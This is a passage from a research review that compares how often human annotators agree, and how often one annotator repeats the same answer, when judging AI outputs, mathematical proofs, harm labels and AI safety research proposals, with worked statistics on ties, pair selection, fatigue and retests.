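Agreement was much lower on research-level mathematics. Schmitt and colleagues' graders rated overall progress on each problem from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating 56.2% of the time and were within one point 89.6% of the time, which is easy to achieve on a four-point scale. Kappa was 0.40, slightly below the 0.43 for experts who chose between two deep-research reports. Expert readers of mathematics therefore don't always agree more than expert readers of prose, though the two kappas come from different scales and so don't show that proofs are harder to judge than reports.

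Some older results are lower still. In *NaturalProver* (Welleck, Liu and colleagues, 2022), university mathematics students judged whether each step of short proofs by an early language model was correct, whether it was useful, and whether it contained particular kinds of error. Fleiss' kappa was 0.24, and it was lower for overall correctness and usefulness. The theorems were simple enough for the researchers to sketch a proof of each from its title. In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), annotators checked individual steps of a model's reasoning, and agreement varied widely even on whether all the arithmetic in a step was correct.

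These results are hard to explain by saying that mathematical correctness is a matter of opinion. The experts who reviewed students' proofs for *LeanSide* found only 4 of 1,159 steps too ambiguous to call correct or incorrect. They worked as a group, so this isn't an agreement rate, but it suggests that most steps in ordinary proofs are either correct or incorrect, even when individual readers fail to identify which.

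### Reading code

Good figures on how often people agree when reviewing code are harder to find. Most evaluations of AI-written code rely on tests, but a maintainer, who decides which changes go into a shared project, may reject code that passes its tests because it is hard to read, repeats something the project already has, or will make later work more difficult. Cognition, a company that makes AI coding tools, grades changes in its benchmark *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) on whether a maintainer would merge them. The reliability of these grades depends partly on whether two maintainers of the same project would make the same decision.

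The closest evidence is from *BigCodeArena*, where experts could run the two programs they were comparing but agreed on the better one only about as often as *Chatbot Arena*'s experts agreed on the better of two conversational answers. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and different pairs, but it gives no sign that people's preferences agree more on code than on conversation.

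### Where the gap lies

Agreement seems to depend less on the subject than on whether annotators have a definite standard to apply. For *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), experts rated candidate questions for a test of the mathematics used in wireless communication. They were judging whether each question was good enough to include, which a proof can't settle. On the 2,454 questions that at least two experts rated, they gave the same rating on a five-point scale 32.5% of the time. When the ratings are reduced to include or exclude, agreement was 64.1% and kappa was only 0.16, lower than for almost any set of preference comparisons.

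In contrast, people can agree closely about prose if the criteria are specific enough. *DRBench Pro* (2026) evaluates long AI-written research reports against detailed lists of criteria. Ten annotators with doctoral-level training checked 12 reports against a total of 3,695 criteria. For each criterion, two annotators independently decided whether the report satisfied it fully, partially or not at all, and kappa was 0.84. That is about twice the value for experts who chose the better of two research reports, and slightly higher than the values for judging proofs correct or incorrect.

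Specific criteria don't guarantee agreement, though. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), experts decided whether an AI system's answer stated a given scientific claim, a task that seems much like checking a report against a criterion. Alpha was 0.53 overall. It was 0.75 for answers about sepsis, 0.52 for cardiology, 0.23 for neuroimmunology and 0.20 for immunology, although the last figure rests on only 16 claims. The researchers had decided beforehand that the experts' labels would be a sound basis for approving an automated judge only if alpha was at least 0.667. An answer can imply a claim without stating it, and experts may differ on how much to read into it.

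The table ranks the main results by chance-corrected agreement. The estimates for Dekoninck and colleagues and for individual statements in Schmitt and colleagues' study are calculated from the published percentages. Those marked "at most" assume that graders gave both answers equally often.

| Source | What people judged | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LaoBench* | Which answer to a question is correct | – | 0.87 |
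| Schmitt and colleagues | Whether a research-level solution has the right end result | 93.7% | At most 0.87 |
| *DRBench Pro* | Whether a research report meets a criterion | – | 0.84 |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Whether a competition proof is correct | 90.4% | About 0.80 |
| Fang and colleagues | Whether a university-level solution is correct | 89.4% | 0.77 |
| Ospanov and colleagues | What mark out of 7 an olympiad proof deserves | 58% | 0.76 (weighted) |
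| *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* | Whether an answer states a scientific claim | – | 0.53 |
| Schmitt and colleagues | How much progress a research-level solution makes, from 0 to 3 | 56.2% | 0.40 |
| Schmitt and colleagues | Whether a solution shows mathematical insight | 68.9% | At most 0.38 |
| Schmitt and colleagues | Whether a solution contains incorrect logic | 66.7% | At most 0.33 |
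| Welleck and colleagues | The quality of an early model's proofs | – | 0.24 |
| *WirelessMathBench-XL* | Whether to include a mathematics question in a test | 64.1% | 0.16 |

Mathematics appears at both the high and low ends of the table, as do judgments that rest on reading prose, if proofs count as prose. The largest and most reliable gap in agreement is between checking something against a fixed answer, by machine or by eye, and making an open-ended judgment about writing on any subject. Agreement on whether a proof is valid is closer to agreement on fixed-answer checks, at least for competition and textbook problems.

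This gap may partly reflect differences in guidance, so it does not directly measure how much easier proofs are to check than preferences. The studies with high agreement on proofs gave annotators guidelines, sample solutions or marking schemes, while Anthropic's crowdworkers had almost no such guidance. Trained annotators with detailed guidelines for labelling responses to extreme requests agreed on harm about as closely as experts agree on proofs.

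The items being judged also differ. Dekoninck and colleagues aimed for problems that models would solve about half the time, so their annotators saw many valid and many invalid proofs. Preference annotators often compare two responses with no serious faults. It might be fairer to ask mathematicians which of two valid proofs is better, and their agreement could be much lower than 90%.

To rule out these differences, a study would have to ask the same people to make both kinds of judgment about the same material, and few do. Schmitt and colleagues' study comes closest, and it supports the view that people agree more when they can compare a result with a known answer. But its highest and lowest levels of agreement are both for judgments about mathematics. Two mathematicians disagreed a third of the time about whether a piece of reasoning contained incorrect logic, although that question usually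 has a right answer too.

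## How much disagreement comes from the way labels are collected?

Some disagreement between annotators comes from how researchers collect the labels. Vague instructions, the treatment of ties and the choice of which responses to compare can each change an agreement rate by ten points or more, even when annotators' opinions stay the same. Fatigue and carelessness probably matter too, but there is less evidence about them.

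### Vague instructions

BeaverTails, a public dataset of harm labels and preference comparisons from Peking University, is a well-documented case of agreement rising after a change of instructions. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *BEAVERTAILS* that crowdworkers initially read a question and a response, judged whether the exchange as a whole was harmful, and ranked several responses to the same question, all in one pass. The crowdworkers and researchers disagreed so much about what was harmful that a large part of the ranking data was unusable. They disagreed most about whether a factually wrong response counts as harmful and how a chatbot should handle contested topics such as gun control.

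Ji and colleagues attributed disagreement to an overly simple criterion and split the work into two stages. Crowdworkers first checked each exchange against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and animal abuse, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the responses. After this change, agreement in quality-control tests rose by about 15% (presumably percentage points). Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

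These figures show how often the research team agreed with the crowdworkers' labels, not how often crowdworkers agreed with each other. The new instructions were only one cause of the rise. The researchers also rejected every batch in the first two weeks, and for much of the project they answered crowdworkers' questions almost daily. The crowdworkers' employer had its own team review the labels before the researchers saw them. The final rate of about 90% also partly reflects the contract, under which the researchers accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of a sample.

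In the finished dataset, which averages more than three annotations per exchange, crowdworkers agreed on 82% of safe-or-unsafe labels, but only 62% of helpfulness comparisons and 61% of harmlessness comparisons. If these are rates for pairs of annotators, kappa is about 0.63 for the safety label, 0.25 for helpfulness and 0.22 for harmlessness. The checklist may have improved agreement on the safety label, but agreement on the comparisons remained at the bottom of the usual range for preferences.

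The ranking guidelines probably left too much to annotators' judgment. They described the safer of two similar responses as having more objective evidence, a more neutral stance, a more balanced view, less legal risk and less ambiguous wording, but didn't explain how to choose when each response was better in some of these ways. The responses may also have been hard to tell apart, because in the dataset's first release they all came from one small model. Annotators always had to rank a response labelled safe above one labelled unsafe, which should have made agreement easier. If the 61% includes pairs that this rule settled, agreement on the remaining pairs was even lower.

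### Ties and other choices about the interface

In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026) had six people compare 120 pairs of AI-written answers, with ties allowed. The researchers excluded one person who agreed less with the others. When two of the remaining five gave different verdicts, 63% of the time one had chosen an answer and the other had declared a tie, and 37% of the time they had chosen opposite answers.

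Casu and colleagues give the five annotators' agreement with each other as 0.56, apparently the share of matching verdicts, and annotators declared ties 23% of the time. These figures imply that two annotators preferred opposite answers in about 16% of comparisons, and that exactly one of them declared a tie in about 28%. We can then estimate how the agreement rate would change under different rules:

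| Treatment of ties | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A tie is a third possible answer | 56% |
| Annotators must choose, and toss a coin where they would have declared a tie | About 65% |
| The calculation leaves out comparisons where either person declared a tie | About 74% |

All three rates describe the same people with the same opinions.

The published chance-corrected values are higher than these rates suggest, with an alpha of 0.47 including ties and a mean kappa of 0.68 when both annotators picked a side. For alpha, and apparently for kappa too, Casu and colleagues recorded each verdict as the name of the model that wrote the preferred answer. Because the study had six models, this method underestimates how often annotators would agree by chance when choosing between only two answers. Recording which of the two answers won would give about 0.32 with ties and 0.48 without, similar to other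 studies of preferences.

When one annotator marks a tie and another marks a slight preference, they disagree only mildly, and they may just differ in how readily they use the tie option. A tie can mean that both answers are equally good or that the annotator can't tell which is better, and only the second is a failure of checking. Forcing annotators to choose turns either kind of tie into a nearly random label, while leaving ties out removes the evidence that anyone had trouble deciding.

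Other features of the interface may also matter. For Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset, weighted kappa was 0.39 when researchers inferred preferences from separate ratings of each response, and 0.49 when annotators compared the responses directly. Seeing two responses together may make small differences easier to notice. But the two methods used different scales, which can change kappa even when people's opinions stay the same.

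*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports a more direct test with three groups of five annotators. One group chose between two responses, another used a five-point scale, and the third used the paper's own method, which records support, opposition and hesitation separately. Agreement with the new method was on average 17.9% higher than with the simple choice and 9.7% higher than with the five-point scale. This is weak evidence, because one unusual annotator in a group of five could account for much of the difference, and the people who ran the test had designed the winning method. Agreement is also hard to compare between groups that gave different kinds of answer.

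### Which pairs people see

Two annotators will agree more often if one response is much better than the other. The formula behind reward models, known as the Bradley-Terry model, shows how large this effect can be. It converts a gap in quality (on the same scale as a reward model's scores) into the chance that an annotator prefers the better response, which in turn gives the expected agreement between two independent annotators:

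| Quality gap | Chance of preferring the better response | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% |

A researcher could therefore get 61% or 91% agreement from the same annotators by showing them different pairs. Gaps of roughly 1.2 and 2.1 would explain the 65% and 80% agreement among OpenAI's researchers on the hardest and easiest pairs of summaries.

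This explanation risks being circular. The model measures quality by how consistently people choose, so a "close" pair is by definition one they disagree on. Two essays that are far apart in quality by any reasonable standard would count as close if half the annotators cared only about style and the other half only about accuracy. To show that closeness causes disagreement, researchers need to measure closeness separately, for example by checking whether one person's scores predict how often other people agree.

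AI judges show a similar pattern when asked the same question twice. Of the models Casu and colleagues tested, the three most consistent repeated their verdict 98 or 99% of the time on mathematics and science questions, and 91 to 97% on open-ended prompts. The drop was largest when the answers were close in quality.

### Fatigue and order

Annotator fatigue could plausibly lower agreement a good deal. In the earlier model of two equally accurate judges, a drop in accuracy from 84% to 76% over a long shift would by itself lower agreement from 73% to 63%.

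There is little direct evidence that this happens with preference comparisons. In the experiment with three groups of five annotators, quality fell by 0.08 an hour for those making a simple choice, 0.06 for those using a five-point scale and 0.03 for those using the new method, but the groups were small. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) tests a system that considers people's mood and fatigue when assigning them work. The annotators are simulated, and their fatigue is set to rise after they have labelled a certain number of items, so the results can't show how quickly real people tire.

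Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that most public evidence of strain among data workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that direct evidence about preference comparisons is limited. They hypothesise that annotators under sustained strain may start to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. They propose tests such as checking whether preferences drift during a session after allowing for changes in topic, model and instructions.

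If they are right, fatigue or distress could bias labels without lowering agreement. Suppose that annotators prefer the more comforting of two responses 50% of the time when they are rested and 65% of the time when they are under strain. If a fifth of the labels come from annotators under strain, the overall rate becomes

0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53.

If rested annotators split evenly between two responses but annotators under strain choose one of them 65% of the time, collecting more labels under strain won't bring that share back to 50%. Strain would also raise the rate at which two annotators agree on the pair from 50% to about 55% (0.65² + 0.35²). Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore warn that quality control based on agreement won't remove a bias that annotators share.

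Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. In another illustration, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suppose that 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and that labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The 1,000 annotators then provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is a guess, because nobody seems to have measured this correlation for preference comparisons.

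The order of the two responses can also raise or lower agreement. If annotators can't tell which response is better and pick the first one 70% of the time, two of them will agree on 58% of pairs when everyone sees the same order. When each person sees a separately shuffled order, as in Casu and colleagues' study, they will agree on 50%. Shuffling is better practice because it stops the habit from consistently favouring one response, but it also removes the false agreement that the habit creates.

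In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), swapping the order of two research proposals changed some AI models' stated probability of preferring one of them by up to 25 percentage points. That result doesn't show how large the effect is for people. The order of items across a session might matter too, since a mediocre response may seem good after several terrible ones, but there is also little evidence on this for human preference comparisons.

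### Inattention and recruitment

Even a modest amount of careless work can lower agreement substantially. Suppose that careful annotators agree 80% of the time on an even choice between two responses, but one label in five is a random click. Both annotators will be paying attention on 64% of items, so their expected agreement is

0.64 × 0.80 + 0.36 × 0.50 = 0.69.

Real inattention may be less random than this. The Anthropic crowdworkers who often preferred responses with broken links presumably read the responses without testing the links. A hurried annotator might also favour the longer response or label everything safe. Such habits can push the labels in one direction, and annotators who share them will agree more.

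Removing unreliable annotators can change the result as well as the agreement rate. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from human feedback datasets in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's harm classification reversed for 18.6% of prompts and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Random labels would mostly have cancelled out, except where the vote was close. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency was biased in one direction.

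Labels that remain after filtering for consistency aren't necessarily correct, because inconsistency can have causes other than carelessness. A conscientious annotator may label the same difficult prompt differently at different times, and someone who calls everything safe without reading it will be perfectly consistent.

Recruitment can raise agreement among annotators. Ji and colleagues chose their 70 crowdworkers from about 200 candidates, requiring them to match at least 90% of the research team's answers on a test. This should screen out people who are careless or have poor English, but it also screens out careful people who disagree with the researchers about what is harmful.

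Dropping an annotator later has a similar effect. Casu and colleagues left out one of their six annotators, who agreed with the others 49% of the time, while the other five agreed with each other 56% of the time. Including that person would have lowered average agreement to about 54%. The change is small, but removing whoever agrees least will nearly always raise the rate, whether or not that person was a poor judge.

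Screening does not always raise agreement. The InstructGPT annotators who had passed OpenAI's test agreed slightly less often than those who hadn't taken it.

### Safety researchers judging proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton wanted to test whether AI models could judge which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. To test the models, they tried to get reliable human labels for this especially difficult judgment. They reported the agreement rate at each stage, so readers can see where the improvement came from.

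Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience gave the proposals overall scores from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. Four researchers scored each set of three proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had about six minutes per proposal to score alone and another four for discussion.

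Baig and colleagues inferred preferences from these scores and compared each researcher with the two in the other discussion pair. Those two had not taken part in the researcher's own discussion, so they provide a better test than the partner would. The numbers of comparisons are in brackets:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
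| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| All | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

Experienced researchers at first agreed barely more often than chance, and discussion alone did not help. The 68% figure covers fewer than a fifth of the comparisons made after discussion. Talking to a colleague may have mostly helped researchers recognise which of their judgments to trust. Agreement was higher for strong-confidence preferences than for the rest, by about 7 points before discussion and about 24 points afterwards.

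Sampling error could easily produce the rise from 59% to 68% in groups this small. A breakdown by person covers 58 of the strong-confidence comparisons after discussion, and 30 of them came from one researcher. That researcher's agreement was 62%, only slightly above the 59% for all their preferences before discussion. Agreement for the other six who expressed strong confidence rose from about 52% to 75%, but they made only 28 of the 58 comparisons.

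Baig and colleagues also checked whether averaging the two partners' original scores would have worked as well as discussion. Averaging gave 57% agreement, compared with 68% after discussion, and they take this as a sign that discussion adds something that pooling opinions does not. They may be right, but the 57% is based on only 44 comparisons. The partners also revised their confidence after talking, so the two rates don't cover the same proposals.

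The score gap made a clearer difference. When Baig and colleagues kept only strong-confidence preferences with a gap of at least two points, agreement rose from 68% to 83% for proposals answering the same question, though this left only 18 comparisons. For proposals answering different questions, it rose from 64% to 79%, with roughly 140 comparisons left. This is better evidence about close pairs than the Bradley-Terry calculation, because one person's scores predicted how often other people would agree.

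One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs that met these conditions, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals, with an estimated agreement rate of 77%.

For many pairs, no researcher in the opposing discussion groups had scored both proposals. Baig and colleagues therefore drew a score for each proposal at random from the available researchers, checked which proposal scored higher, and left out ties. They think this slightly underestimates agreement, because people use the five-point scale differently. A stricter calculation used only the 50 of 92 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, and found 83% agreement.

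#### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions, and an AI model sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| Other | 19% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
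| One researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| It was unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% |

Misreadings, confusing text and uncertainty about the question account for 28% of the disagreements. Clearer proposals, clearer instructions or more time might have prevented most of these. Another 9% came from missing knowledge, which a literature search could supply. The shares are approximate because the same model summarised the discussions, devised the categories and sorted the disagreements into them.

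Disagreements about factual predictions are harder to resolve. Whether a technique will generalise may have a right answer, but nobody can check it before someone does the research. Disagreements about priorities may not have a right answer. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a simple proposal as a sensible first step, while another thought it lacked novelty. They understood each other's reasons but kept their original rankings.

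#### Testing models against the labels

Baig and colleagues then asked AI models to predict the researchers' preferences on the 92 pairs. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, at 60%, while the others scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Fable 5 scored only 48% at a low effort setting, so its 60% depended on reasoning at length.

The comparison with the researchers' 77% is not entirely even, because the researchers had talked to a colleague before giving their final scores and Baig and colleagues had selected pairs that showed signs of a clear preference. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time.

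Some of the models' errors may also come from applying a different standard than the researchers did. The instructions told researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but models given the same instructions often focused on this anyway. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. The sample is small, but the result resembles the early disagreement in BeaverTails, which arose partly because annotators and researchers were judging different things.

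### Does higher agreement mean more correct labels?

Raising agreement makes labels more accurate if it corrects mistakes. When two researchers disagree because one has misread a proposal, they can check the text to see who is right. If one reader of a proof has overlooked an error, the other can point it out.

Discussion can also produce agreement because people persuade one another, which may partly explain why OpenAI's researchers agreed 95% of the time after discussing the summaries. Baig and colleagues found no overall improvement when they compared researchers with people outside the discussion.

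Filtering out hard cases raises agreement without improving annotators' judgment. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of pairs with quality gaps of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators will agree on about 70% of them. Dropping the pairs with no gap raises agreement to 77%, and also dropping those with a gap of 1 raises it to 85%.

The labels that remain after filtering are more likely to be right, so filtering can be a good way to build a benchmark or a training set. But the higher agreement rate no longer describes the original task. The 77% for TASTE is an estimate for 92 selected pairs, so the initial 53% is a better guide to how often two researchers would agree about an ordinary pair of these proposals after reading them briefly.

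Detailed instructions may also lead annotators to agree on how to apply a questionable rule. The BeaverTails guidelines classify encouraging people to take part in demonstrations as violence and incitement. They count a response that wrongly describes January 6, 2021 as the date of a Ukrainian presidential election as safe, because the error doesn't concern safety, law or morality. An annotator who thinks that peaceful protest is harmless, or that false political information is harmful, could still follow these rules and match the research team perfectly.

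Ji and colleagues were aware of this danger. They did not ask for 100% agreement, partly because it would have been unrealistic and expensive, but also because it might have introduced more of their own biases. Their instructions probably made it easier to tell whether a response met the stated standard, but agreement between people trained to apply that standard can't show whether it captured what is actually harmful.

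Shared tastes can have a similar effect even without strict rules. The ten researchers in TASTE came from a single fellowship programme and a single research centre. Baig and colleagues had five AI models compare the proposals on importance, tractability and novelty. The researchers' final preferences correlated at 0.36 to 0.51 with the models' judgments of novelty, but only at 0.07 to 0.23 with their judgments of importance. If the researchers were drawn to new ideas for their own sake, they could agree with each other and still be poor judges of which project would do more to make AI safe. Alternatively, the models may be bad at recognising important research.

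## Does the same person give the same answer twice?

Two annotators may disagree because their views differ or because each answers inconsistently. An agreement rate between people can't separate these causes. Retest agreement, which is how often one annotator gives the same item the same label on a second occasion, helps to separate them.

If 60% of people always choose response A and 40% always choose response B, two people picked at random will agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. They will also agree 52% of the time if everyone instead chooses A with probability 0.6 each time they are asked. But retest agreement is 100% in the first case, where all the disagreement comes from stable differences between people, and 52% in the second, where it is all noise.

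### Separating noise from stable difference

Real annotators are usually somewhere between these extremes. For a single comparison, let *p* be the probability that a particular person chooses A. That person will give the same answer twice with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 1 − 2*p* + 2*p*².

Write *m* for the average of *p* across people, and *s* for the average of *p*². Average retest agreement is then 1 − 2*m* + 2*s*. Two different people agree with probability *m*² + (1 − *m*)² = 1 − 2*m* + 2*m*². Subtracting one from the other gives

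retest agreement − agreement between people = 2(*s* − *m*²).

The quantity in brackets is the variance of *p* across people. It is zero when everyone has the same probability of choosing A, and largest when half always choose A and half always choose B. For a whole dataset, we average both agreement rates and the variance over all items. With three or more labels, the difference between the two rates equals the sum, over labels, of the variance across people in the probability of choosing that label.

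If retest agreement is 85% and agreement between people is 70%, the average variance is 0.075, and people disagree with themselves on 15% of items and with each other on 30%, a difference of 15 points. Noise therefore accounts for half of the disagreement between people, and stable differences between them account for the other half.

If everyone is equally consistent on every item, 85% retest agreement means that each person gives their usual answer about 92% of the time. Two people's usual answers would then match on about 79% of items, so removing the noise would still leave agreement below 85%. Noise hides some stable differences, because an annotator who slips may happen to agree with someone they would normally disagree with.

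#### What a retest can miss

The formula assumes that people judge the item afresh the second time. If they remember some of their answers and repeat them, measured retest agreement will be too high. Suppose the true retest rate is 75% and agreement between people is 70%. If annotators repeat a fifth of their answers from memory, measured retest agreement rises to 80%, and the apparent stable difference between people grows from 5 points to 10.

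A longer interval reduces this problem but gives people time to change their minds, and the formula counts a considered change of view as noise. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) cites two earlier studies in which annotators became less consistent as the interval grew. One compared intervals of a week, two weeks and a month, and the other intervals from a few minutes to a few days. Fading memory and changing opinions could both explain the decline.

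Misreading the instructions can also produce stable differences between annotators. An annotator who wrongly believes that the instructions classify every factual error as harmful will make the same mistake both times. Someone who always picks the longer response without checking it will also repeat their answers. Stable differences can come from taste or values, but a high retest rate doesn't show that they do, or that anyone's answers are right.

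Testing consistency without repeating any comparison is one way to avoid the memory problem. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, proposes checking whether annotators who prefer A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. A single set of three comparisons is a weak test, since someone who tosses a coin for each one will pass 75% of the time. An annotator who always prefers the longer response will pass every time.

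### Retests on other labelling tasks

Retests are rare in research on language technology. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found only 56 that reported retest agreement, over half of them about machine translation. Many of those studies repeated items within the same session, so annotators could easily have remembered their answers.

Abercrombie and colleagues ran their own retest on four tasks with an interval of two weeks. Annotators judged whether a text was offensive, whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective, and whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The remaining task, anaphora, was to decide whether an expression referred to something. Thirty crowdworkers started the study and 16 completed both rounds. Because the same people labelled the same items, we can apply the formula directly:

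| Task | Retest agreement | Agreement between people | Difference | Share of disagreement due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | 74.4% | 68.3% | 6.1 points | 81% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% | 5.6 points | 85% |
| Entailment (whether a sentence follows) | 72.6% | 58.6% | 14.0 points | 66% |
| Anaphora | 80.5% | 76.2% | 4.3 points | 82% |
| All tasks | 74.2% | 66.7% | 7.5 points | 77% |

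The last column divides the rate at which people disagreed with themselves by the rate at which they disagreed with each other. By this measure, about three-quarters of the disagreement between people was noise. Stable differences between people accounted for only about a fifth of the disagreement even on offensive language, where we might expect firm and differing views.

These shares may not apply to ordinary items, because the researchers chose 50 items per task that had divided earlier annotators. The differences for individual tasks are also uncertain, since agreement varied widely from item to item. But annotators' individual retest rates ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%, and all of them had a 100% approval record on the recruitment platform, so the inconsistency did not come from a few careless people.

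Surprisingly, the largest stable difference between annotators was on entailment, which is a matter of language and logic rather than taste. Annotators may have consistently applied different standards for how strictly one sentence must follow from another. If so, clearer instructions might remove much of this difference.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two rates to tell subjective items from ambiguous ones. They expected people to disagree with each other on both kinds of item, but with themselves only on ambiguous ones. To test this, two researchers read the items and labelled each one subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, and even after they had settled their differences, the labels didn't predict either rate. It is therefore hard to tell why people disagree about an item by reading it.

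A small study of similarity ratings found much more stable answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators rated how alike two AI responses were on a scale from 1 to 5, first overall and then separately for meaning and form. Each annotator saw three pairs a second time, with the responses in reverse order. Across the three kinds of rating, 53 of 72 repeated ratings were identical and none moved by more than one point. Ratings from two different annotators were within one point of each other only 78 to 84% of the time.

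Annotators agreed with each other least when rating meaning (alpha was 0.33), but these were also the ratings they most often repeated exactly, 19 times out of 24. This suggests that they differed consistently, perhaps because they had different ideas of what counts as the same meaning. However, they may have remembered some of their answers, because the repeats came in the same session, though after at least 12 other items.

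#### Consistency when there is a right answer

People can be almost perfectly consistent when firm rules settle the answer. For *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a specialist labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents, which reuse stock phrases. When a phrase came up again weeks or months later, the specialist assigned the same part of speech 99.3% of the time and the same grammatical head (the word that another word depends on) every time. These rates are an upper bound for the whole collection, because stock phrases are the easiest material to label consistently.

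Even when a question has a right answer, the same person may answer it differently the second time. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), experts marked errors in AI-written descriptions of video clips and later repeated the task for 90 descriptions. For the Italian descriptions, retest kappa was 0.66 for wording that sounded like English, but only 0.26 for describing the wrong action and 0.28 for naming the wrong character. The experts may have missed an error once, or put the same error in different categories, since "misattributed action" was also an option. Changing tastes are an unlikely explanation, because the experts could check actions and characters against the video. Some categories had fewer than 30 errors, so these values are rough.

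Repeated answers can also change systematically. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The labels followed a similar sequence both times, but started one step apart. A retest would count these changes as noise, although they look more like a shift in where the expert thought each stage of the story began.

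### A retest of preferences

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest of preferences between chatbot responses. The study tested whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants supplied queries from their own ChatGPT history and a profile of personal memories. They compared two responses to each query, one written with access to their memories and one without, and said which they would prefer to receive. They answered on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle.

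Ten participants returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time:

| Original preference | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Participants were judging answers to their own questions, using information about their own lives, so lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the changes. The responses also weren't almost identical, because the researchers had picked the pairs in which memory made the biggest difference.

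Some of the 24 changed answers may have been mild shifts, because moving from a preference to "about the same" counted as a change, just as a reversal did. In the main dataset, 18% of judgments were ties. If ties were equally common in the second session, about 10 of the 24 changes were reversals, and retest agreement excluding ties was about 83%.

Strong preferences are plausibly more stable than slight ones, but this retest is too small to establish it. The 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points. The overall rate has a margin of error of at least 11 points, and probably more because the 75 comparisons came from only ten people.

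The researchers tested their reward model only on "much better" preferences, partly because the others were so inconsistent. They describe its accuracy of 72.8% as approaching the retest rate of 73.9%, but a model's accuracy can exceed the retest rate, just as it can exceed the rate of agreement between people. A model that always predicted the response each person usually favoured could match about 85% of their choices.

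The formula can't separate noise from stable difference here, because nobody else judged the same pairs. Using another study's agreement rate won't work either. OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other on 72% of summary comparisons, more often than these participants agreed with themselves. Under the formula, when the same people judge the same pairs, they can agree with each other more often than with themselves only through sampling error.

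### Do annotators have preferences at all?

People sometimes answer a question without having an opinion about it, and researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. In a 1964 study of political surveys, Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same question at different times were often only weakly correlated. Some respondents seemed to have no stable view and to be answering out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant.

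A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. How the question is asked can change which option the person prefers. For example, people respond differently to a treatment when told that its survival rate is 90% than when told that its death rate is 10%. They may also choose one option over another but score the other higher when rating each separately.

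Ghafouri and colleagues argue that both problems are common in the labels used to train chatbots. They think developers should establish whether annotators have preferences before deciding how to combine those preferences. They accept that an inconsistent annotator can still provide information. Someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a reward model could reasonably learn, but would give the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time.

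#### The evidence from PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses during conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Neither dataset systematically retested people, so the researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more.

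By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The researchers then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given different scores to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. They sorted these by the apparent cause:

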